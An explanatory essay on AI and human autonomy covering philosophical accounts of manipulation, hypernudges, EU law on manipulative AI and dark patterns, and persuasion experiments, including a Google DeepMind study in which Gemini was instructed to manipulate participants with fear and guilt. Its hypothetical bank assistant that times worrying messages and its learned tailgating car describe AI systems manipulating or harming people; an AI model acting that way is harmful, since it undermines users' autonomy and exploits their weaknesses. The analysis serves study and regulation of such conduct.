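# Human Autonomy and AI: Influence, Personal Choice, Worker Surveillance and Operation Without Human Control

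## What does autonomy mean, and how can an AI system reduce it?

Autonomy is a person's effective capacity to act on beliefs, values and reasons that are in an important sense their own. The word combines the Greek for "self" and "govern". *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) traces it to political thought, where it meant the self-determination of city-states. Philosophers now mostly apply it to individuals. Moral and legal responsibility depend on autonomy, as does the rule that doctors need a patient's consent. It is also the usual ground for objecting when someone overrules an adult for that adult's own good.

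The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes basic autonomy, a minimum that most adults meet, from ideal autonomy, which perhaps nobody reaches. A person can also be autonomous in general but not in one respect, like a smoker who runs her own life but cannot control her smoking. Most serious worries about artificial intelligence (AI) are about losing autonomy in particular respects. For example, a video feed might reduce its users' control over their evenings, or over what they come to believe about a vaccine, though hardly anyone thinks it leaves them unable to govern their lives.

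### Machine autonomy is something else

Engineers also use "autonomy" to describe a property of systems. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an AI agent's autonomy as how far its designers mean it to work without its user taking part. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, call this "functional autonomy" and attribute it to bees, buffaloes and robot vacuum cleaners. On their account, human autonomy also requires the ability to weigh reasons and resist impulses. The term "machine autonomy" distinguishes the engineering sense from human autonomy.

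A machine can gain autonomy in one sense without people losing it in the other. Some roboticists have mixed the two senses and written of a "transfer", as if a fixed stock of autonomy passed from people to machines. The philosopher Carina Prunkl argues against this view in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the 'autonomy' of AI*, using the example of Sarah, who is busy and asks her friend John to buy her groceries, telling him to choose what he wants. John works without supervision, but Sarah has given up no autonomy, because she asked freely and knew what she was asking for. The reasoning is almost the same if a shopping agent replaces John.

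Prunkl then considers a harder case, in which Sarah has no time to shop and has to ask John to do it. She now depends on John, but people also depend on electricity and on one another, and if autonomy meant independence, nobody would have any. Prunkl argues that what matters is whether the dependence is legitimate and morally defensible. That test is vague, and judgments about real cases depend mostly on it. Still, the narrower conclusion holds that machine autonomy does not by itself reduce human autonomy. An automated loan refusal can severely limit an applicant's life, but a clerk following a rulebook could limit it just as much.

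"Agency" also has several meanings. In engineering, it often means what a system can do, as distinct from how closely anyone supervises it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent with few tools and no supervision as having low agency and high autonomy, and one with many tools that keeps checking with its user as having high agency and low autonomy. Other researchers use the two terms almost interchangeably. Agency has yet another meaning when applied to people.

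### Authenticity and agency

In *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (2023), Prunkl divides autonomy into two parts. Authenticity, the internal part, means that a person's beliefs, values and motives are their own and not the product of manipulation or distortion. Agency, the external part, means that the person can act on those beliefs and values, which requires meaningful options. An AI system reduces authenticity if its use unduly distorts what people believe, want or decide. It reduces agency if its use limits their liberties or opportunities, or stops them from carrying out decisions that matter to their lives.

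Prunkl's discussion of authenticity covers deception, manipulation (roughly, covert influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making) and the formation of adaptive preferences, which are preferences a person has formed to fit the options available. In the philosopher Jon Elster's standard example, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that he does not want them. In Martha Nussbaum's graver example, Vasanti, a poor working woman in India, stayed with a husband who beat her, partly because she had come to see such abuse as a woman's lot. Prunkl worries that software that preselects what people see may lead them to want only that. Philosophers disagree about whether every adaptive preference lacks autonomy, and some, such as Serene Khader, think a person can hold one autonomously. Evidence that a system changed someone's tastes is therefore not enough to show that it reduced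 their autonomy.

The agency part of the list includes lost opportunities, such as when a racially biased algorithm keeps patients from health care, and lost freedom under large-scale surveillance. It also includes paternalism and the loss of competence that may follow when people routinely outsource decisions.

That last item is hard to classify because most philosophers count competence among the internal conditions of autonomy, alongside authenticity. These competency conditions include self-control, adequate information and the capacity to reflect. Someone who has let software manage her money for ten years may still have every option she ever had but no longer know how to judge between them. Her problem is internal, but it affects what she can do. Prunkl's two headings work well enough for sorting harms, though some harms belong under both.

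An AI system can also increase autonomy. It supports authenticity when it helps a doctor notice a bias or helps someone think through a complicated choice, and it adds to agency when it gives a person access to health care.

### Which desires are a person's own?

Procedural accounts of autonomy judge whether a desire is a person's own by how the person relates to it, and set no limits on what the desire is for. The best known comes from Harry Frankfurt, who was writing about free will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, later writers adopted his theory as a model of autonomy. Frankfurt noticed that people have desires about their desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that craving. When she takes the drug, her will is not the one she wants. Frankfurt contrasts her with a "wanton",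 who has no preference about which of his desires he acts on. A user who scrolls until two in the morning and wishes she felt no pull to do so has the addict's conflict on a smaller scale.

Critics replied that if oppression or manipulation can corrupt what a person wants, it can also corrupt what she wants to want, and that adding a third level of desire would only repeat the problem. For example, a hypnotist could implant both a desire and the desire to have it, and the victim would pass Frankfurt's test. Gerald Dworkin, who had held a view similar to Frankfurt's, later revised it. His later account holds that autonomy involves the capacity to ask whether one identifies with one's desires, but does not explicitly require that one identify with them.

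For John Christman, by contrast, a desire is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it if she reflected critically on how she came to have it. Alienation here means a negative judgement or a negative emotional reaction, and the reflection must itself be free of distorting influences. This account is the most useful for AI because it makes the history of a preference matter. Prunkl draws the practical conclusion that watching what users do cannot show whether a system manipulates them. Someone has to find out whether they endorse their decisions once they have had a chance to reflect.

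Yet some people pass Christman's test and still seem to lack autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes Paul Benson's example of an eighteen-year-old student who does well and has many friends, but feels bad about her looks and spends heavily on correcting them. She has absorbed the fashion industry's norms so deeply that learning where they came from might not bother her. Substantive accounts address such cases by making values part of the definition of autonomy. In strong versions, certain desires, such as a desire to be enslaved, are incompatible with autonomy however they arose. Weaker versions require an attitude such as self-respect.

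Marina Oshana goes further and argues that autonomy depends on a person's circumstances. She holds that an autonomous person must have actual power over the important matters of her life, and that endorsing her situation cannot replace that power. In Oshana's view, a wife who defers to her husband in everything lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient". A newly freed prisoner who longs to go back to jail is autonomous, since nobody now controls him. Writers usually group Oshana with the substantive camp, although her requirement concerns a person's situation and not the content of her desires. Opponents find the view disrespectful because it allows an outsider to tell a competent woman that the life she has considered and accepted is not really hers.

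The dispute affects whether a use of AI counts as reducing autonomy. Suppose an employer tracks a warehouse worker's every movement, and she has thought about it and does not mind. For Christman, she may well be autonomous in that respect. For Oshana, it depends on how much control over her work the tracking leaves her. Procedural accounts such as Christman's are better suited to questions about influence, where the concern is how a person came to have a belief or desire. Oshana's account is better at identifying domination, which can exist even when people willingly consent to it.

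### Is the ideal too individualist?

If autonomy requires freedom from outside influence, it is impossible, because nobody chooses their parents or first language, and people think with concepts they learned from others. It would then make little sense to accuse AI systems of taking autonomy away. Critics also call the ideal culturally narrow. It grew out of modern Western thought and, they say, glorifies the self-made man who needs no one.

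Defenders of autonomy no longer require a person to step outside all her attachments at once; she can examine them piecemeal. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, she also doesn't need to be able to change every feature of herself. She lacks autonomy with respect to a feature only if she feels deeply alienated from it and cannot change it.

According to relational accounts, which feminist philosophers developed from the late 1980s, autonomy depends on relationships and social conditions. In causal versions, relationships build the capacity for autonomy, as when parents and teachers make people able to choose, but can also stunt it. In constitutive versions, social conditions are part of autonomy itself. Oshana, for example, requires that a person have real power, and Laitinen and Sahlgren count respect from others as one component of autonomy. In both versions, influence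 is harmless in itself. Autonomy suffers when influence damages a person's ability to assess it, or when social arrangements leave her no say.

Work on Ubuntu, a southern African tradition that understands persons through their relations with others, applies the complaint about Western assumptions directly to AI ethics. Tiribelli (2023), in *Decolonizing AI Ethics*, argues that the usual principle of autonomy misses harms tied to the legacy of colonisation, and draws on relational philosophy and Ubuntu to rethink it. However, the University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) finds that writers on AI often invoke Ubuntu only to affirm values everyone already shares. It makes an exception for data governance, where Ubuntu challenges the assumption that one informed individual's consent is enough to justify collecting data. This challenge has force because a person who uploads an address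 book discloses facts about everyone in it.

The relational reply works well against the charge that autonomy means isolation, but less well for people whose ideal is not self-government. *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* argues that the theories of Oshana and Andrea Westlund fail to explain the agency of members of Egypt's Women's Mosque Movement, who aim to perfect their moral capacity.

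### The systems, and where people stand in relation to them

Four kinds of AI system raise most of these concerns. A recommender system predicts what a user will respond to and ranks content or products accordingly. Social networks, video services and online shops all use recommenders, and their catalogues are so large that some automatic ranking is unavoidable. Recommenders therefore control much of the selection, order and framing of options, which philosophers and economists call choice architecture.

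Decision algorithms score or sort people, such as loan applicants or defendants awaiting a ruling. The Hertie School's *The threat to human autonomy in AI systems is a design problem* uses criminal risk scores to show that such a tool can affect both the judge and the defendant. The judge may feel pressure to conform to the score, and the defendant is judged partly on how other people with similar profiles behaved.

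Chatbots converse in ordinary language and adapt their answers to what the user has told them. People use them for advice and company as well as facts, so a chatbot can influence a decision while the person is still making it.

AI agents carry out multi-step tasks and take actions for a user, such as buying, sending or deleting. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) adopts a definition from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that also includes a growing range of goal-directed action and limited external control. Many agents run on the same language models as chatbots.

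An AI system can reduce autonomy in two ways. Sometimes it is a tool, and the harm follows from a purpose that people chose. In Facebook's "emotional contagion" experiment, published in 2014, researchers filled some users' timelines with mostly cheerful or mostly gloomy posts from friends, without telling them, and the users' own posts shifted in the same direction. At other times the system acts as an agent and finds a harmful method that nobody specified. In 2017, El Mhamdi and colleagues imagined two self-driving cars following each other down a narrow lane, where the nervous passenger in front keeps braking except when the car behind is very close. Software that minimises the second car's journey time could learn to tailgate, which would frighten him out of braking. Rules about use can address the first kind of harm, but the second also requires changes to the technology itself. Most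 real systems combine the two. For example, a feed that learns to promote conspiracy videos because they hold attention has found its own way to serve a commercial goal that the company set. In either case, the duties fall on people. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that AI systems cannot literally respect or disrespect anyone, but that designers and users have a duty to make them as they ought to be.

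A second set of terms describes a person's role while a system operates. With a human in the loop, a person takes part in each decision, as when software proposes a drug dose and a doctor approves it. With a human on the loop, the software adjusts the dose itself while a nurse watches and can step in. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) calls these participatory and supervisory oversight, and judges fully independent operation inappropriate in many healthcare settings. Out of the loop means that nobody takes part in the decisions or follows them. Designers may intend this, or it may happen because the nurse has stopped looking at the screen, even though the hospital's paperwork still describes her as on the loop. The human in these terms is usually an operator, and the patient, whose body and life are at stake, may have no place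 in the loop.

### One word in the guidelines, several demands

Nearly all official guidelines on AI include a promise to protect human autonomy, but the term's meaning varies among the several that Prunkl compares. The European Commission's expert group wanted no "unjustified coercion, deception, or manipulation". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) promoted the "capacity for human determination". A European ethics group asked for control over autonomous systems and knowledge about them. Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls, in a widely used synthesis of AI principles, asked for the protection of human decision-making power. The Commission's white paper did not define the term.

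The expert group's demand concerns authenticity, while the others mainly concern agency, and meeting one kind of demand does little to meet the other. Rules against covert political targeting, for example, would not give the passenger of a driverless car authority over its functions. The demands about agency are also unclear about whose agency they protect. Floridi and Cowls want humans to decide which decisions to delegate and to be able to take them back, but Prunkl observes that "humans" could mean users, operators or citizens. On one reading, an employer who freely delegates the shift rota to software satisfies the principle even if the staff who work the shifts had no say.

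More recent documents still categorize these risks differently. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) places manipulation under malicious use, loss of control under malfunctions, and "risks to human autonomy" under systemic risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, has a single category for the loss of human agency and autonomy. It covers people who delegate key decisions, systems whose decisions diminish human control, and the feelings of disempowerment and mental enfeeblement that might follow. An expert who rates that category as severe could have any of these in mind.

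It is more useful to name the concern and then ask which part of autonomy it touches.

| Concern | Part of autonomy at stake | Typical harm |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Authenticity | A person acts on a belief or desire that a system distorted, and would disown it on reflection |
| Personal choice | Agency, and authenticity where preferences adapt | Options narrow unseen, or the person loses the skill of choosing among them |
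| Monitoring at work | Agency | Workers lose their say over pace, method and breaks, and cannot effectively object |
| Out-of-the-loop operation | Agency | A system takes a consequential action and nobody is in a position to notice or stop it |

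## When does influence by an AI system become manipulation?

Manipulation is the standard example of influence that reduces a person's autonomy. Philosophers still disagree about what distinguishes it from harmless influence, but lawmakers have had to set a legal boundary anyway.

Suppose a bank puts an AI assistant in its app and trains it to get customers to choose Plan A, a savings plan that earns the bank higher fees than the alternatives. Ines, a customer in her forties, has no savings. The assistant could get her to choose Plan A in several ways.

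*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines rational persuasion as giving someone reasons they can think about and evaluate. To persuade Ines this way, the AI system would set out each plan's fees, likely returns and withdrawal rules, and argue that Plan A suits someone who wants a fixed monthly payment. She could check all of this and disagree.

A nudge changes how options are presented to steer Ines, but leaves every option open. For example, the assistant might list Plan A first with its box already ticked, and she could untick it with one tap.

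Coercion narrows her options until only one makes sense. For example, the bank could threaten to cancel the overdraft she needs for her rent unless she signed up. She would know what was happening, as she would with persuasion.

Deception works through a false belief. The assistant would tell her that the offer ends at midnight when it does not.

An AI system can manipulate someone without saying anything false. Suppose a bank's records show that Ines, a customer, checks her balance late at night in the week before payday, and that customers who do this are more likely to sign up for its products when they are worried. At 11:40 one night, the bank's AI assistant tells her that people her age who put off saving often regret it. This is true, but Ines doesn't know why the message came at that hour. Susser and colleagues count deception as one kind of manipulation, and they would count this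 message as another.

### Three accounts, and a hard case for each

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. The influence is covert if she is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by asking herself what was affecting her. Some weaknesses are biases that nearly everyone has, such as judging a price against the first number they saw. Others are personal, like Ines's worry before payday. On this account, people who discover they were manipulated feel "played" because they thought they understood their own motives and did not. The account also identifies two ways Ines loses autonomy: she may act towards an end she did not choose, and for reasons she has not endorsed.

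Open guilt trips are a problem for the view that manipulation is always hidden. Suppose the assistant tells Ines that her daughter will have to support her in old age. Ines sees the tactic, resents it and signs up anyway. Many people would call that manipulation, even though nothing was hidden. Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator tried to hide the strategy and failed. Once Ines knows about the influence, they argue, it becomes one more thing for her to weigh. But people can't always discount a pressure they have noticed, such as guilt or fear.

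The philosopher Robert Noggle instead defines manipulation as an attempt to give someone a belief, desire or emotion that is faulty by the manipulator's own standards, such as a false belief or an excessive fear. If the assistant's makers think Ines has no reason to feel guilty, the guilt trip is manipulation whether or not she sees through it. By this definition, an honest adviser who wrongly believes that Plan A is best and says so with feeling is not manipulating anyone.

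The 11:40 message is harder for Noggle's account to explain. Ines has no savings, so some worry is appropriate, and the message contains nothing false. Noggle could reply that worry at that hour keeps her from comparing the plans and is therefore out of proportion. That may be true of some customers, but the message produces no faulty state in one who stays calm enough to compare, even though the bank chose the hour hoping she would be weak. A defender of Noggle's account can still point to what the bank was trying to produce, but then needs evidence of the bank's aims as well as the customer's state of mind.

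Michael Klenk, another philosopher, treats manipulation as a kind of carelessness. On his view, someone manipulates when they choose a method of influence without caring whether it shows the other person the reasons she has. The late-night message is a clear case, because the bank picked the hour to increase its sales. The guilt trip also counts.

The problem with Klenk's account is its breadth. Suppose the bank's software tests fifty messages and keeps whichever brings in the most customers, and the winner is a clear and honest comparison of fees. Ines reads it, thinks it over and signs up. She has received a good argument, but the software selected it for the customers it brought in, regardless of whether it was good. Klenk's account seems to imply that the bank manipulated her. That verdict is defensible, because the software would have dropped the honest message as soon as a scare story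 sold better, but it describes the bank's process better than it describes Ines's decision.

Klenk's view also has a practical advantage for AI systems, because an investigator can often find out what a company optimised a system for but is much less likely to establish what a customer felt or noticed at the time. The hidden-influence account is still better at explaining what the customer lost.

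### Can influence be disclosed and still manipulate?

Much depends on what the company discloses. The bank might mention in its terms of service that it "personalises communications", but Ines would learn almost nothing from that about why she got a particular message at a particular time. The influence would still be hidden in Susser and colleagues' sense. A label disclosing that she is talking to an AI system wouldn't explain the message or its timing either.

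Suppose instead that the bank explained in the message that it had sent it now because she tends to worry at this hour. On the hidden-influence account, the message could then hardly count as successful manipulation. Noggle could still call it manipulation because an explanation may not remove a faulty emotion, and Klenk could because disclosing a careless method does not make it careful. Disclosure would probably still weaken many tactics. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher Luc Bovens's remark that nudges "typically work better in the dark".

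### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation requires intention, and Noggle's account requires a manipulator with standards of their own. A language model probably has neither in the full sense. Yet a system trained to maximise sign-ups could produce the 11:40 message without anyone at the bank having thought of it.

One response is that the company is the manipulator, because it chose the target and did not ask how the software would reach it. This fits Klenk's account, in which the fault is indifference, but it works less well if the company took care and the software developed the behaviour anyway.

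Another approach is to say that a system has an aim in the relevant sense if it behaves as though it had one. If the assistant drops guilt when guilt stops working, switches to flattery, and keeps whatever raises sign-ups, then we can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it is trying to get her to sign up, whatever is happening inside it. This is enough to describe what the system does, but not to blame it.

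A third option is to ignore intention and look only at effects, but almost anything can distort a decision by accident, including a badly worded menu. Intention matters less for Ines than for the bank. If she would disown her decision on learning how it came about, her authenticity has suffered whether or not anyone intended it. Intention mainly affects who is to blame and what penalty they deserve.

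### Nudges and hypernudges

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the case for nudging in their 2008 book *Nudge*. People make most decisions quickly and with unreliable shortcuts, so the way someone arranges their options affects what they choose. A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, and diners are more likely to take what is there. Thaler and Sunstein argue that since no arrangement is neutral, the cafeteria might as well put the healthier food there, while still letting diners choose cake. Similarly, an employer can enrol staff in a pension by default and let them opt out.

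Susser and colleagues think some such nudges are manipulative. A nutrition label is not, because it is visible and helps people reflect, but the cafeteria nudge plausibly is, because it works outside diners' awareness and uses a bias. They add that manipulation counts against a nudge, but that the nudge may still be justified if it does enough good.

The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the term "hypernudge" for what happens when software builds the choice architecture. Susser (2019), in *Invisible Influence*, explains the idea by asking what would happen if the cafeteria rearranged itself for every person who walked in. Websites and apps routinely do this. They collect data about a user, predict what she will respond to, adjust the options and their framing, and then adjust them again based on what she does. In the savings app, Ines might ignore a morning message about interest rates and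 open an evening one about retirement. The next week's messages would all come in the evening, and a week later the app might show her Plan A right after she checks her balance.

Susser uses an example from research by Marijn Sax and colleagues on health apps. When the Garmin Connect app detected that a user had walked less than usual, it showed her a graph of the decline beside "10 Healthy Work Habits". One of the ten was an advertisement for a $40 sleep programme, in the same format as the advice. The user had bought a fitness tracker to look after her health, and the app used the tracker's measurements to help decide when to advertise to her.

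Habit makes this kind of influence harder to notice. Susser borrows Martin Heidegger's observation that a carpenter focuses on the nail rather than the hammer. People used to an app likewise focus on its content rather than its layout, and Susser argues that this leaves them open to influence by whoever controls the layout.

Defenders of nudging can argue that personalisation changes little. An app must show something first, so it may as well show something the user is likely to want, and she can scroll past it if she dislikes it. This argument has considerable merit. A savings app that reminded Ines of her own goals when she tends to act on them would help her.

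Some choice architecture is unavoidable, since the bank must list its plans in some order. But the bank does not need to study Ines's worries to choose that order. It could list the plans by cost, or let her sort them.

An easy opt-out protects a customer less when the software adapts to her choices. A diner who declines the salad in a cafeteria is done, but an app can use each refusal to adjust its next attempt, and it can keep trying indefinitely with millions of customers at once. She also has to know that someone is steering her before she can decide to resist.

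The most important difference is whose interests the influence serves. Thaler and Sunstein's planner steers people towards what is good for them, whereas the bank steers Ines towards what is profitable for the bank. Sometimes these coincide, but when they don't, there is no basis for claiming that the nudge helps people choose what they would want on reflection.

None of this shows how strong hypernudges are in practice. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt "stressed" or "useless"; Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica boasted of fitting advertisements to voters' personalities, but Susser takes no position on whether its tactics worked. Such cases are better evidence of what companies can attempt than of how far they succeed, which has to be measured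 in experiments.

### What the EU's AI Act prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act directly bans manipulation by AI systems. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*, and the European Commission adopted non-binding guidelines on it two days later. The Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* lists four conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply, with a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm.

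The ban covers placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service and using it, so it binds both the company that supplies the assistant and the bank that deploys it.

The system must also use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. Subliminal techniques work outside conscious awareness, like an image that flashes past too quickly to register. Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or psychological weaknesses. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The Commission's first draft of the law covered only subliminal techniques, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* traces the other two to European Parliament amendments.

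The Commission takes the broader view on both of the disputed philosophical questions. A technique can qualify as manipulative even if people are aware of it, as long as they cannot control or resist its effect. It can also qualify if no human intended it, for example because a system learned manipulative tactics from its training data. "Merely incidental" behaviour is exempt if the provider has taken suitable precautions. A chatbot that makes up facts may fall outside the ban on similar grounds, if its provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive settings such as health care.

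The third condition is that the technique has the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision. The impairment must lead them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Authorities normally ask how an average member of the targeted group would react, but they can consider a particular individual if the manipulation is highly personalised. They can act before the distortion happens if it is likely.

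Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. In one of the Commission's examples, a well-being chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and steers them into excessive exercise without rest or water, and someone has a heart attack. The ban would apply even if the provider intended none of this. Breaches carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and anyone affected can complain to a national authority.

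The 11:40 message almost certainly wouldn't break the law if Plan A costs Ines €40 a year more than the alternative, because the harm would be too small. The bank is using an AI system, and the European Commission's examples of manipulative techniques include personalised messages that exploit individual weaknesses. Whether the message appreciably impaired Ines's judgement is arguable. The number of customers wouldn't make up for the small harm to each one, because the Commission counts scale as relevant to significance but also wants the effect on each individual to be material and significant.

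The law and the philosophy differ most on this point. For Susser and colleagues, covert steering wrongs Ines even if she ends up with the better plan, whereas under Article 5(1)(a), lost autonomy counts only when it leads to some further serious harm. It would therefore be difficult to apply the ban to a chatbot that gradually and covertly shifted its users' opinions, unless someone could connect the shift to a harmful decision.

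A companion rule, Article 5(1)(b), bans the harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The list does not include grief or loneliness. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, object to such lists because a person's vulnerability can change within months, for example after a diagnosis, a divorce or the loss of a job. They would still use group membership as one warning sign among several, since a child's vulnerability may never show in a conversation.

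Some of these omissions are deliberate. The Commission wants the prohibitions interpreted narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines, and it excludes "lawful persuasion" from them. Less serious manipulation, and tricks that involve no AI, are left to other laws.

### Deceptive design and the Digital Fairness Act

Designers call many of those tricks "dark patterns", interface designs that exploit users' weaknesses to get them to act against their own interests. Examples include free trials that turn into paid subscriptions and refusal buttons that are hard to find. EU law on them is patchy. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans deceptive and manipulative interfaces only on online platforms, and exempts practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. Consumer law often prohibits dark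 patterns, but regulators have had to prove unfairness case by case.

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, a regulation that would replace the consumer directive of 2005. The explanatory memorandum to the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) states that the directive predates the attention economy, personalisation and in-app purchases. The act is not yet law, and as of 12 November the European Parliament and the member states' governments had not yet taken positions on it.

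Article 10 would forbid traders to design or run an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". An annex lists designs that would always be unlawful, and the Commission could extend the list without new legislation. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that there are ten, including false claims of low stock, pre-ticked add-ons and nagging pop-ups. The list also includes repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, so it would restrict one of the main advantages a hypernudge has over a cafeteria layout. Where the Commission itself enforced the rules, it could fine traders up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

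Article 10, as worded, has no threshold of significant harm, so it could cover the €40 case, which the AI Act does not. It is less certain to cover the 11:40 message, because regulators would have to treat the timing and wording of an assistant's messages as part of an "interface". The proposal's rules on personalised advertising would not help Ines much, because they protect minors and restrict the use of sensitive categories of data, such as health data. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission had favoured a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities in its impact assessment, but the relevant article does not contain it.

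The proposal would also redefine vulnerability to include any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that circumstances, as well as age or disability, can make a consumer vulnerable. But the gravity requirement could exclude a customer who is tired and short of money at the end of the month.

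The sharpest criticism concerns features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and endless scrolling, which services would have to let users switch off. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) argues that this leaves users to protect themselves against designs that companies have tested on them. The Commission considered having such features off by default but rejected this, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Yet 58% of the consultation respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, expects a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusal tedious and people blamed the law. The worry is consistent with the case for nudging, because if defaults are as powerful as Thaler and Sunstein think, an off switch that few people look for will change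 little.

Industry disputes the need for the law. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology trade association, published a joint letter in March noting that the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board had found the evidence not robust enough. The board's opinion dates from October 2024 and concerned an earlier review of consumer law, so it does not cover the impact assessment published with the proposal. That assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in consumer losses. The figure includes lost time, such as hours of unwanted scrolling, so it depends on how that time is valued.

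## How much do conversations with AI change what people believe and do?

Since 2025, well over 100,000 people have taken part in experiments where they talked to chatbots instructed to change their minds. A single conversation often shifts opinions by about ten points on a 100-point scale, and most of the shift fades within months. Most of these experiments measured all persuasion, honest or not, so only some bear directly on manipulation.

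### Google DeepMind's test of manipulation

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) set out to measure manipulation. They tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in nine studies, one for each combination of subject (public policy, finance or health) and country (the UK, the US or India).

Participants first marked their view on a scale from 0 to 100. One British policy question was whether to let police use live facial recognition in public. In the finance studies, people split an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and in the health studies they chose between two supplements. About a third of participants then read six cards that favoured one side. The rest chatted with Gemini for at least five exchanges, without knowing that its goal was to win them over to one side. For half of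 them, Gemini's instructions called for manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. For the other half, the instructions set the same goal but ruled out deception and made-up facts. Afterwards everyone marked their view again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The funds, supplements and campaign groups were fictitious.

The table gives the share of people who switched to the promoted side, among those who started on the other one.

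| Subject | Cards | Chatbot with a goal only | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The chatbot had its largest effect in finance, where it also affected what people did with real money. About 62% of those who talked to the manipulative version staked some of their bonus on their chosen strategy, compared with 52% of those who read cards. In public policy, the chatbot raised petition signing from 34% to about 40% but had no clear effect on donations. In health, it had no clear effect on either action. The researchers suggest that Gemini's safety training made it repetitive on medical subjects, and participants did find it less helpful there. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users, which made it harder for the chatbot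 to outperform them.

Results in India differed from those in Britain and America in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen a view they already held, but more likely to sign, seek advice or pay. A model that seems safe in tests on British volunteers could therefore have different effects elsewhere.

Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative tactics separately from changes of mind because either can occur without the other. They hold that trying to bypass someone's reasoning wrongs that person even if the attempt fails. Counting tactics also has a practical advantage, since developers can do it before releasing a model. If the count predicted influence, it would make a convenient safety test.

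So far, how often an AI uses manipulative tactics does not predict its influence well. A second language model searched the policy conversations for eight such tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when Gemini was given only the goal. Yet about the same share of people changed their minds on policy in both cases. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to produce less change, while those that disparaged a group of people or cast doubt on the user's other sources tended to produce more. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear mainly when people were already resisting.

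These results don't rule out that manipulative tactics work. The team counted the tactics only in the policy studies, but the instruction to manipulate made the clearest difference in health, where it raised the share who switched from 41% to 55%. The count is also uncertain because the second model, though it did well on clear examples, matched human judgement only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones. The comparison with cards measures the effect of a whole conversation, including any honest arguments Gemini made.

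### Political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest experiments on political opinion. 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a model that argued for one side. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. On average, the models moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

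The same models were 41% to 52% more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word message. Smaller studies had suggested otherwise. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither interactive nor tailored messages clearly outperformed a generic one.

The two teams roughly agree about tailoring. In the British experiments, giving a model information about the user's opinions, and in some versions her age and politics, added less than half a point on average to its persuasive effect. This weakens one common fear about AI persuasion, but it doesn't settle the worry about hypernudges, the constantly adjusted choice architecture described earlier. The experiments tested personalised arguments, without timing them for moments when someone was, for example, worried about money.

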